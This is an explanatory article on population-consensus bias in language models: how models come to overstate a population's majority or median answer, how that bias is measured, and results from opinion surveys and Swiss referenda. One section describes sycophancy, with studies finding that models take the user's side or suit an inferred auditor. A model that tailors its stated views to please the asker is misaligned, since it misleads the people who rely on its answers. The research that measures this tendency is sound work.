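# Population-Consensus Bias in Language Models: Majority Answers to Opinion Questions and Where They Come From

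## What population-consensus bias is

Population-consensus bias is the tendency of a language model to give a population's majority or median answer to a contested question more often than that population gives it. Suppose a survey asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and 60% of residents answer yes and 40% no. A model that reflected this split would answer yes about 60 times in 100, while a model with the full bias would answer yes every time. Most residents would agree with any one of the biased model's answers, but its answers as a whole would leave out the view of the 40% who said no.

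That description combines two properties of the model. Direction is which answer the model favours, and whether the population favours it too. Concentration is how much of the model's probability falls on its favoured answer, compared with the share of people who hold that answer. A model can match the population in direction without being too concentrated, and it can be far too concentrated on an answer most people reject. On the car question:

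| How often the model answers yes | Its favoured answer | Do residents favour it? | Model's share minus residents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | yes | yes | +40 points |
| 60% | yes | yes | 0 |
| 52% | yes | yes | −8 points |
| 5% | no | no | +55 points |

Only the model that always answers yes has population-consensus bias. The model that answers no 95% of the time also gives one answer most of the time, but it is the minority's answer.

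Models differ in how often they side with the majority and in how concentrated their answers are. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested a range of models on 48 Swiss referenda. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote on 97.9% of them. xAI's Grok voted yes on only three and matched the popular vote 60.4% of the time. A model that answers no to almost everything will still agree with the public whenever the public votes no, so a moderate agreement score is no evidence that the model tracks public opinion. In a ten-question comparison in *SocioBench* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct exaggerated the skew of real survey answers, while Qwen3-32B tended to spread its answers more evenly.

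Repeating one answer counts as a bias in a model, though not in a single person asked the same question a hundred times, because one model answers very many people and researchers use models to stand in for survey respondents. Each model can also be counted as one respondent. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name a member of everyday categories such as trees and fruits, and for 14 categories gave each model a single vote. The top answer took 75% of the models' votes, against 34% for the top answer among people, yet models and people shared a top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories. Naming a tree is not an opinion, and the human answers came from US undergraduates around 2004, so the study is better as an illustration that models can concentrate on an answer other than people's most common one than as a measure of opinion bias.

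### Majority, modal and median answers

When a question has two possible answers and there is no tie, the most common answer is also the majority answer. With more than two, the most common answer may not be a majority. A majority answer is one that more than half the population gives. The plurality answer, also called the modal answer, is the one that more people give than any other, whether or not they are a majority. If the answers have an order, there is also a median answer, which has at most half the population on each side of it.

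Take a statement about the car ban with these responses:

| Response | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 40% | 40% |
| Agree | 15% | 55% |
| Disagree | 10% | 65% |
| Strongly disagree | 35% | 100% |

No response has a majority. The modal answer is "strongly agree", which 40% of people chose. The median answer is "agree", because 40% of people are on one side of it and 45% on the other, though only 15% chose it.

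A model that always answers "strongly agree" and a model that always answers "agree" both give a kind of consensus answer, but a researcher who checks only for the modal answer will miss the second. The second model overstates the share of people who give its answer by 85 points, compared with 60 for the first. Merging the responses into "agree" and "disagree" creates a 55% majority and makes the two models look identical. On a polarised question like this one, a bias towards the median looks like moderation, even though few people hold the moderate position.

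### How a model comes to give an answer

Developers build a model in stages, and a preference for one answer could enter at any of them. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it assigns more probability to the token that comes next. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with governors, dates and web-page clutter.

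Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on example prompts paired with the responses it should give. Preference training uses judgements of which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses those judgements to train a second model to score responses, then adjusts the language model towards high-scoring ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the language model on the compared responses themselves. A further stage applies reinforcement learning to tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Opinion questions have no result to check, so this stage should affect the model's answers to them only indirectly, unless the developer mixes in open-ended chat.

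The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models at every stage of training, which makes them a useful example. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that base training of the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days and post-training about 9. They also deliberately included instruction data in a late phase of base training. The "base" model was therefore trained on some assistant-style text, which makes it harder to attribute its opinions to ordinary writing alone.

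A trained model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has adjusted them. Under the formula in *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), applying a temperature T amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. If a model gives yes 60% and no 40%, sampling at temperature 1 keeps that split. The probability of yes rises to 69% at temperature 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, it approaches 100%, and sampling becomes equivalent to greedy decoding.

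A model whose probabilities perfectly match the residents' answers will show the full bias under greedy decoding and none when sampled at temperature 1. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) makes the same point about text in general. If a continuation is right in 45% of contexts, always writing it over-represents it. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature increased the error against human surveys under every prompting method tested.

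Researchers can't always control this setting. According to Aboulalaâ, several leading models now accept only their default sampling settings. When Parikh requested temperature 0, 47 of the 105 models returned answers as varied as before. Greedy decoding causes some over-concentration itself, so over-concentration under ordinary sampling is much better evidence about the model.

### Which population

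The same answer can be the consensus in one group and a minority view in another. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) propose matching the share of a population that gives each answer as one goal for AI systems. They leave open which population a general chatbot such as ChatGPT should match.

The most common choice is a national public, since pollsters have already measured its answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveyed work up to October 2026 and found that studies trying to match a population's shares of answers used countries and regions more often than whole populations or subgroups. But the national public is not the group that made the model. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), the views that enter a model are those of the people who wrote the web text, the crowd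 workers who give feedback, and the developers who make the high-level choices about data and training.

These groups can disagree. Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often things appear in text, so someone who posts a thousand times counts for far more than someone who never posts. A base model could reproduce the split among web authors exactly and still get the public's majority view wrong. Annotators, the workers who compare responses in preference training, are an even smaller group. Other models are another possible population. When Parikh asks models to name a tree, 95% of the answers are oak, compared with 31% of people's first responses. A model that always answers oak is therefore only slightly more concentrated than other models, but about three times as concentrated as people.

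Even when the public is well defined, a model can match its overall opinion while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, one favouring an option by 80% to 20% and the other opposing it by the same margin. A model that swaps the two groups' views still gets the overall 50–50 split exactly right.

### Sycophancy, conformity, partisan lean and settled facts

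Several other tendencies can lead a model to the majority's answer, and asking one question once won't tell them apart.

A sycophantic model agrees with the user. If the user opposes the car ban, it opposes the ban too, while a model with population-consensus bias still answers yes. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that nine large models almost uniformly took the user's side on euthanasia, online betting and veganism, even when the user asked directly for the model's own view. A model with a strong consensus bias would have given the same answer to users on both sides.

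The harder case is a user who states no view. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked models which answer the person behind a plain survey prompt would prefer, and the models picked the Democratic-coded option 75% of the time. A cue that the asker was conservative shifted answers about thirteen times as far as describing the asker as a retiree, a student or an ordinary American. An apparently neutral prompt may therefore imply an audience, and an answer that suits that audience could be mistaken for the public's answer.

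Conformity is agreement with other speakers in the same conversation. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) describes 150 runs in which groups of models discussed bitcoin or veganism, starting from a lopsided majority for or against. The groups typically converged. But groups that began in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while those that began against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, groups drifted towards approval. Conformity alone would have preserved the starting majority, so the models also had a leaning of their own. These runs don't show whether that leaning matches any public's view.

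Partisan lean is agreement with one party or ideology. Majorities side with different parties on different questions, so a partisan model will agree with the public on some and not on others. Partisan lean can still be hard to separate from population-consensus bias. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, most models agreed most with Die Mitte and the FDP, parties of the Swiss centre and centre-right. DeepSeek matched Die Mitte on 88.4% of votes and the federal government's recommendation on 89.1%. A centrist model and a majority-following model give the same answers when the public votes with the centre, so only referenda that the centre lost can distinguish them.

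Agreeing with the majority on settled facts is not population-consensus bias. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers, which can be conclusively verified or which the overwhelming majority accepts, from merely reasonable ones, which have inconclusive evidence or the support of a substantial part of the population. If people split 97 to 3, a model that always gives the majority's answer overstates that answer's share by only three points. An option's fame can also be mistaken for consensus. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a strong link between wrong answers and popular ones on factual questions. In its most adversarial test, however, every wrong option was more popular than the right one, so any mistake would count towards the link. In any case, a famous wrong answer is a factual error, which is weak evidence of how a model handles disagreement.

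### What "persistent" could mean

A bias might persist when the wording changes. If most people want the city to ban cars, a model that follows the majority will answer yes when asked whether the city should ban them and no when asked whether it should keep allowing them, while a model that habitually answers no will do so both times. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement, although no clear pattern emerged in German or Polish. Adding information is a weaker test than reversing the question. In the Swiss study, models were 81–96% consistent across three levels of background information, but Grok's share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25% when it received the full text.

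Persistence across personas means that the model keeps giving the majority's answer when told to answer as someone else. The right benchmark depends on the persona. If 80% of retirees oppose the car ban, a model playing retirees should answer no about 80% of the time, and still answering yes every time would be a failure. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found that a mismatch between models' answers and those of US demographic groups remained after such instructions. A persona might also change which answer the model gives without making its answers more varied, so that every simulated retiree answers no and every simulated student yes. Consistent with this, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found that post-trained models roughly doubled the real differences between groups.

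Persistence across training stages means that the base model already has the bias and post-training fails to remove it. The direction and concentration of the bias can arise at different stages. If a base model answers yes to the car question 60% of the time and the assistant built from it answers yes 95% of the time, the direction came from pretraining and the excess concentration came later.

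## How a model's opinions are measured against a population's

To say that a model answers yes to the car question 95% of the time, a researcher must first decide what counts as an answer. They can read the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters, ask the question many times and count the replies, let the model write freely and classify the text, or ask it what percentage of people would give each answer. These methods can give quite different results for the same model and question.

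### Four ways to read a model's opinion

Santurkar and colleagues used token probabilities, as did many later survey studies. The researcher labels the possible answers A, B, C and so on, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and records the probability the model gives each letter as its next token. The researcher then divides each probability by their sum to get a token-probability distribution. One query produces the whole distribution, with no sampling error. The method also suits base models, which, as *Look at the Text* (2024) points out, follow instructions too poorly to write answers that a researcher can interpret. It suits commercial models less well. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey Response Generation* that OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unlikely answer might have no recorded probability.

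An assistant's first token may not match its answer, because it may open with "Sure" or decline to take a side. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, took 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys and compared the letter with the highest first-token probability to the answer the model went on to write. For Meta's Llama 2 chat models, the two differed 66% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 13% at 70 billion. Refusals explained only part of the mismatch. Even for the largest model, C was the most likely first token about 85% of the time when the prompt included a formatting example that ended in "Answer: C", compared with 32% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter.

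Repeated sampling counts finished answers instead. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, drew 50 replies at temperature 1 for each version of each survey question. This method comes closer to what users would receive and doesn't need access to the model's probabilities. But every answer requires a query, and the counts have sampling error. If a model answers yes 60% of the time, 50 replies will usually give an estimate between 46% and 74%. Rare answers are easy to miss. Huang and Zhang (2026) calculate in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that a model that has given the same answer 21 times in a row could still have a 13% chance of giving the other one.

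Sampling doesn't remove the effect of wording either. Tjuatja and colleagues added to questions the kind of typos and scrambled letters that don't change people's answers, and the answers of all nine models they tested shifted significantly on at least some sets of questions. They had to leave out GPT-4 because it so rarely gave a valid answer.

Sampling can also return far fewer answers than the model can name. In a study of consumer preferences, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that 300 repeated requests for a single choice produced two distinct answers, while one request for a full distribution produced 35. They used a temperature of 0.2, which itself narrows the choices, and picking a flight destination is not a contested opinion. Still, the two methods would lead to very different descriptions of the same model.

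Free-text responses are closer to ordinary use, since few people ask a chatbot to pick A, B, C or D, and they can also change the result. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the Political Compass Test, a popular multiple-choice questionnaire. Models gave substantively different answers when the prompt didn't force them to choose, and different answers again when they could respond at length. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) moved further from the survey format by having models reply to 4,600 real posts by politicians in 23 countries.

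Researchers then have to identify the position each response takes, usually with another model. Osman and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 27B to label each response as support, opposition, neutral or uncertain. Human checkers agreed with its label on 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments on quoted posts. Other studies report weaker agreement. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two judge models' scores correlated at 0.74 with a human coder's. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average of three judges correlated at 0.63 with human ratings, though the sample came from the condition where the judges agreed with one another least.

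Judge errors affect measured concentration more than measured direction. Suppose a model supports the car ban in every reply and the judge mislabels one reply in five. The model's top answer will still be identified correctly, but its measured share will be 80% instead of 100%, so the model will look more balanced than it is. A judge model may also have political leanings. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) argues that these cannot be separated from the judge's labels, so the study used one judge each from China, the EU and the US. The judges agreed least on the Russia–Ukraine war.

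Hedged replies are also hard to code. If a model lists arguments for and against the ban, a judge may code the reply as neutral, which could look like the median answer on a five-point scale, even though the model may have declined to answer. A good coding scheme distinguishes neutral answers from non-answers. It also separates opinions from statements of fact, as *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* does for topics such as climate change.

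For a verbalized distribution, the researcher asks the model to write out the percentage of people who would give each answer. This measures the model's estimate of public opinion, which may have little to do with the answer it gives when a user asks the question. If 60% of a population would answer yes and 40% no, a model could report those percentages exactly and still show full population-consensus bias by answering yes every time.

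The best method depends on the purpose. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods on 32 million simulated responses to American and German political surveys, with each prompt describing one real respondent. Asking the model for a probability for each possible answer, then averaging over respondents, gave the best overall match to subgroups. Token-probability methods often did worse, and they were much less stable when the researchers reversed the options or replaced their text with letters. Among the largest models, agreement across these formats was 0.27 for first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the model had to choose one valid answer, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Ahnert and colleagues recommend against using token probabilities to simulate surveys. But their goal was to predict people's answers, and for a researcher looking for bias in a model, a method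 that brings its answers closer to people's may hide that bias.

### Distance, alignment and entropy

Once the researcher has a distribution for the model and another for the population, they need a way to compare them. Let pᵢ be the share of people who give answer i, and qᵢ the model's share. The total variation (TV) distance is

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

Total variation (TV) distance is the fraction of answers that would have to change to turn the model's distribution into the population's. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. TV distance ignores the order of the answers, so on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", it treats a difference of one step the same as a difference of three.

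The Wasserstein distance counts the steps. If Pₖ and Qₖ are the running totals of the two distributions up to answer k, then

W = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|.

With n possible answers, the distance W can be at most n − 1. The normalized alignment score is 1 − W/(n − 1), where 1 is a perfect match.

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. The normalized version, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n, is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when all n possible answers are equally common. It doesn't depend on which answer is most common.

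Suppose people's answers on a four-point scale are 10%, 45%, 30% and 15%. The second answer is both the modal and the median answer, and the entropy is 0.89. Here is how four hypothetical models would score:

| Model's answers (%) | Top answer | Model's share minus people's share on that answer | TV distance | Alignment | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 100, 0, 0 | second | +55 points | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0 |
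| 25, 25, 25, 25 | none | – | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 10, 30, 45, 15 | third | +15 points | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0, 0, 100, 0 | third | +70 points | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0 |

The model that always gives the second answer has a TV distance of 0.55, because 55% of people chose something else and would have to change their answer to match it. Those who gave the first or third answer would move one step and those who gave the fourth would move two, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.10 + 0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.70. Dividing that by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment of 0.77.

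That model always gives the most common answer, yet it scores worse than a uniform guesser, which has a TV distance of 0.25 and an alignment of 0.90. The model that swaps the shares of the two middle answers scores better than the uniform guesser, even though its top answer is wrong. Alignment is also nearly the same for a model that always gives the people's top answer (0.77) as for one that always gives the third answer (0.73). A distance score therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model's top answer matches the majority's.

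Wasserstein distance also favours the median. In the polarised car-ban example, a model that always gives the median answer, "agree", has an alignment of 0.60, while one that always gives the modal answer, "strongly agree", has 0.53. TV distance reverses the ranking, putting the modal model closer to the population (0.60) than the median model (0.85). A study that reports only alignment scores will therefore understate a bias towards the middle.

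A study of population-consensus bias should separately report direction (how often the model's top answer is also the population's) and concentration (how much the model overstates that answer's share). A comparison with uniform guessing helps with both. With four options, for example, a random guess matches the population's top answer a quarter of the time. When people are split 51 to 49, a mismatch means very little.

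### What option order does to the results

These measures are of little use if a model responds to the letters labeling the answers instead of the answers themselves. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey and compared the models' token probabilities with the answers of about 3.2 million people. Americans split almost evenly on the question about sex, while most answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Yet each base model's answers had about the same entropy on both questions. All the models had substantial "A-bias", a tendency to pick whichever answer is labeled A, and the smaller ones came close to giving the same letter every time.

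The standard remedy is to ask the question with the options in every possible order and average the results. The paper illustrates this with the childbirth question. When A is yes and B is no, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. When the options are swapped, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. Taken alone, the first version suggests that the model answers yes 88% of the time, and the second suggests 16%. The average is 52%.

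After this adjustment, the base models' answers were split almost evenly among the options on every question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to people's, but they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

In the opinion surveys used in earlier work, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models generally seemed to best represent the groups whose own answers were most evenly spread. Santurkar and colleagues had found base models closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. These are the income, ideological and religious groups whose answers in those surveys are nearest to uniform, so a model that chose answers uniformly at random would produce the same ranking.

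This undermines claims about whom a model represents that rest on alignment scores alone, and claims about concentration that rest on a single order of options. Averaging over option orders fixes only part of the problem. A model that always picks A looks completely certain under any one order and evenly split after averaging, and neither result describes an opinion. The average can show which answer the model leans towards once its preference for certain letters cancels out. To judge how concentrated the model's answers are, a researcher also has to check whether it gives the same answer under each order.

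The critique has limits, though. The census questions ask about things like sex, health insurance and employment. A model has none of these, so it's hard to say what a good answer would be. On the opinion surveys, the researchers tested whether alignment tracks how evenly a group's answers are spread. That leaves open whether models' top answers match people's once the order of the options is balanced. The researchers also took models' answers from the probabilities of the option letters, and written answers seem to be more stable. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options ten times, written answers varied less than first-token answers in five of six models.

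More recent results suggest that the effect of option order depends heavily on the model. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer scale moved the average answers of the small model Phi-3-mini by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and Zhang asked frontier models for verdicts on 240 moral vignettes, 21 times each, with the order of the options balanced. Even the three models most easily swayed by a user's opinion gave the same verdict all 21 times on 175 to 223 of the vignettes. Because the vignettes come from a collection with consensus verdicts, this uniformity is weak evidence of over-concentration on contested questions, but it makes option order unlikely to drive most answers of current frontier models. Shuffling the options is still an easy precaution. According to *GYROval* (2026), telling models that the options are in random order doesn't remove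 the bias, and permuting them is the only workable remedy for models that researchers can reach only through a company's interface.

### When a model's estimates and its answers disagree

Even when the order of the answer options is balanced, how opinions are measured can matter more than which model is tested. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five models to match the answers of particular demographic groups and countries on political, cultural and book-preference questions. The average total variation (TV) distance was between 0.23 and 0.29 when the models wrote out percentages. It was between 0.46 and 0.55 when calculated from token probabilities, which the paper reports for three of the models. Uniform guessing scored 0.36, so it was more accurate than the token probabilities.

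As the worked example showed, such a result doesn't mean that the models favoured the wrong answers. Their probabilities may instead have been too concentrated. One of the researchers' corrections helps to separate these explanations by rescaling the token probabilities with a temperature, which can't change which answer is most likely. This reduced GPT-4's distance from 0.550 to 0.273, so about half of it came from how concentrated the probabilities were. Llama 3 70B's distance fell only from 0.495 to 0.469, which suggests that more of its error lay in which answers it favoured.

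The usual reading of this gap is that models can describe a distribution of opinion that they fail to reproduce in their own answers. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested whether the description and the answers agree on the most likely answer. It asked three open-weight models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical person from each of the survey's 66 countries and regions. The verbalized distribution and the token-probability distribution had different top answers on 37% of questions. On those questions, a model that says most Mongolians would choose one answer will choose another when told to answer as a Mongolian, at least under greedy decoding.

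When the models were not instructed to represent a country, their token-probability distributions were also much more concentrated than people's answers, and their verbalized estimates were slightly more even. People's answers had an average normalized entropy of 0.77, compared with 0.17 to 0.51 for the token-probability distributions, depending on the model, and 0.83 to 0.87 for the verbalized estimates.

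Neither method had a clear advantage in direction, which Liu and colleagues scored by how close each distribution's top answer came to the country's top answer on the scale. The token probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.81, and the verbalized distributions between 0.77 and 0.81. The verbalized distributions had clearly better alignment scores, at 0.84 to 0.88 against 0.77 to 0.80, because of how their answers were spread. A study that reported only alignment would therefore make the verbalized distributions look much better informed about public opinion than their top answers were.

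The flatness of the estimates also raised the scores of populations whose answers are evenly spread. When Liu and colleagues ranked the 66 populations by their alignment with the verbalized distributions of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread unusually evenly, so a uniform guess would have scored 0.863, close to the model's 0.888. For the United States, the model scored 0.892 and a uniform guess 0.800. The model's scores for the two countries are nearly equal, but it beat a uniform guess by only 0.025 for Mongolia, compared with 0.092 for the United States. This is the problem Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues identified, now found in a newer model and with a different method of elicitation.

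Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the token probabilities and the verbalized distribution, meant to keep the top answer of the first and the general shape of the second. Across six models and three sets of questions, the average had the same top answer as the token probabilities 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the verbalized distribution alone. The TV distance from people's answers rose from 0.29 to 0.34. The average may be useful for simulating a survey, but it is poorly suited to detecting bias, because the verbalized distribution is too flat and mixing it in removes much of the over-concentration that a researcher would want to measure.

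Many researchers who use models in place of survey respondents rely on emulation, in which the model answers repeatedly, each time as a different individual, and the researcher pools the answers. In estimation, the model directly states what share of the population would give each answer. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two methods on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. The paper divided respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, for a total of 1,680 question-group pairs. For each pair, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini either estimated the group's answers in one reply or answered 20 times as a member of the group, giving its reasons before each choice.

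Direct estimates were closer to the real distribution than pooled simulated individuals on 77% of the pairs, as measured by normalized Wasserstein distance. The methods differed most in spread. On average, the standard deviation was 0.042 too large for the direct estimates and 0.423 too small for the pooled individuals. In many cases, all 20 simulated individuals gave the same answer. Chance can't explain a shortfall this large, even though 20 draws can miss a small minority.

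Pooling simulated individuals also gave a less accurate average opinion than estimation, which came closer to the group's mean answer on 73% of the pairs. Emulation therefore did more than exaggerate a correct majority. Gong and colleagues didn't report how often either method picked the group's most common answer, and a method can get that answer right but the mean wrong. If 55% of a group say yes and all 20 simulated members say yes, the mean is off by 45 points even though the majority answer is correct.

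GPT-4o-mini is a small model by current standards. Its training data run to October 2023, seven months after the survey was published, so some of its estimates could be recall, although the researchers think it unlikely that the data included the results for each group. Recall would help estimation more than emulation, making the gap look larger than it would on a new survey. The exceptions still fit the general pattern. When a real group was nearly unanimous, the simulated individuals' identical answers were sometimes closer to the truth than the direct estimate, because the group had almost no disagreement for them to miss.

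## How often models give the majority or median answer

Few studies count how often a model's top answer matches the public's. Most early work reported distance scores, which don't reliably show this. The early surveys still contain some evidence about direction, and a later study of Swiss referenda measures it directly.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The polls cover topics from gun rights to personal relationships and record how the US public and 60 demographic groups within it answered. The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and scored how closely each model's token probabilities matched people's answers.

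All nine models matched the public's opinions poorly. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback matched the public worse than its base models did.

This is partly because OpenAI's RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, which lowers its score whenever people disagree. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also compared it with a sharpened version of each ideological group's opinions, using a temperature to shift weight onto the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. For example, its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%.

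This was early evidence that a model could give a group's most common answer far more often than its members do. But the groups were liberals and moderates, and a model that always gives their most common answer will disagree with the public whenever those groups do. On religion, however, the model's answers were closest to those of conservatives.

A more recent experiment suggests that such concentration isn't unique to text-davinci-003. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) paired 20 OpinionQA questions with five personas each and asked every pair 50 times. For 57 of the 100 pairs, all 50 answers were the same. A real person would also repeat themselves, so this isn't a bias in itself. A second, more informative test stated in the prompt what share of the answers each option should get. For every target that called for a mix, the model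 gave the same answer in more than 94% of 200 calls at temperature 1. When the 70% target was switched from A to B, the model's answer switched too, but it never produced a 70–30 split. The model therefore gave the stated majority answer almost every time, but an ordinary opinion question doesn't state which answer that is, so the model would first need to have learned what most people think.

How often a model gives the majority answer would also depend on which population's majority is used. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, which the company had trained with RLHF and a short list of written principles. Its answers were most similar to those of people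 in the US, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries.

One of the questions asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, but 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. If the remaining respondents all chose democracy, the model's answer matched the majority view in the US but overstated its share by about 40 points. The same answer would have been chosen by about half of Turks and a small minority of Russians.

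When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "depends on the situation" a probability of 67%. Among Russians, 42% said it was acceptable and about 31% said it was unacceptable, so at most 27% could have given the model's favoured answer. In its written reply, the model added that it doesn't make moral judgments, so its answer may have been closer to a refusal than to a moderate opinion. When the prompt asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave "morally unacceptable" 74% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%, although "acceptable" was the more common answer among Russians. Durmus and colleagues chose these questions as illustrations, so they don't show how often a model's favoured answer is the majority's.

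### Swiss referenda

Referenda suit that question better because each has a known majority. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Joel Barmettler had nine leading models vote on 48 Swiss federal proposals put to a public vote between March 2021 and March 2026. The winning side's share ranged from 50.4% to 84.1%. In the main test, each prompt contained the title and date of the vote and a summary from the official voter booklet, in German, and told the model to answer only yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, which left eight models.

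The table shows how often each model voted with the public. A vote is close if the winning side got at most 55% and decisive if it got more than 60%.

| Model | All 48 votes | 13 close votes | 27 decisive votes | Model's share of yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 92.3% | 100% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 92.3% | 96.3% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85.1% | 69.2% | 96.2% | 45% |
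| Command A | 79.2% | 53.8% | 88.9% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.9% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 65% |
| Mistral Large | 70.8% | 53.8% | 85.2% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 38.5% | 88.0% | 54% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.4% | 53.8% | 74.1% | 6% |
| *Always voting no* | *54.2%* | *31–54%* | *63–74%* | *0%* |

The last row follows from the others. GPT-5.4 voted yes 23 times and disagreed with the public once. Grok voted yes three times and agreed with the public 29 times. Both can be true only if voters rejected 26 of the 48 proposals, so a program that always voted no would have agreed with the public 26 times, three fewer than Grok. It would have agreed at a higher rate on the decisive votes, matching the public on 17 to 20 of the 27, so a score of about 70% on those votes is less impressive than it looks.

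Grok and Mistral mostly voted no, but all of their yes votes, three from Grok and eight from Mistral, went to proposals that passed. If Mistral's eight yes votes had been random, the chance that all eight would go to proposals that passed would have been less than one in a thousand. Their yes votes therefore reflected some information about which proposals the public would accept or had already accepted.

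Barmettler ran the models at temperature 0 and recorded one answer per prompt, so the study measures direction but not concentration.

The same models appeared further left on an abstract questionnaire than on the referenda. Smartvote, an online guide for Swiss voters, asks for positions on 75 policy questions. Barmettler gave it to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. All 66 fell in a narrow band left of the parliament's centre. On Smartvote, the leading models agreed with the left-wing SP 4 points more than with the centrist Die Mitte, whereas on the referenda they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the SP. How far left a model was on Smartvote didn't predict whether it would vote with the left (correlation −0.25, p = 0.55).

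A left-of-centre questionnaire result is therefore weak evidence that a model will oppose the majority on an actual proposal. It is also at most indirect evidence of how the models compare with the majority, because Smartvote compares them with politicians, whose centre may differ from the public's.

Barmettler's preferred explanation for the difference is that Smartvote questions concern principles, while a referendum concerns a specific bill with costs. Left-wing parties also recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will agree with them less even if it hasn't moved to the right. This second explanation fits Grok and Mistral, which rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, but it fits the other models less well because most of them voted yes about half the time.

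### Could the models have remembered the results?

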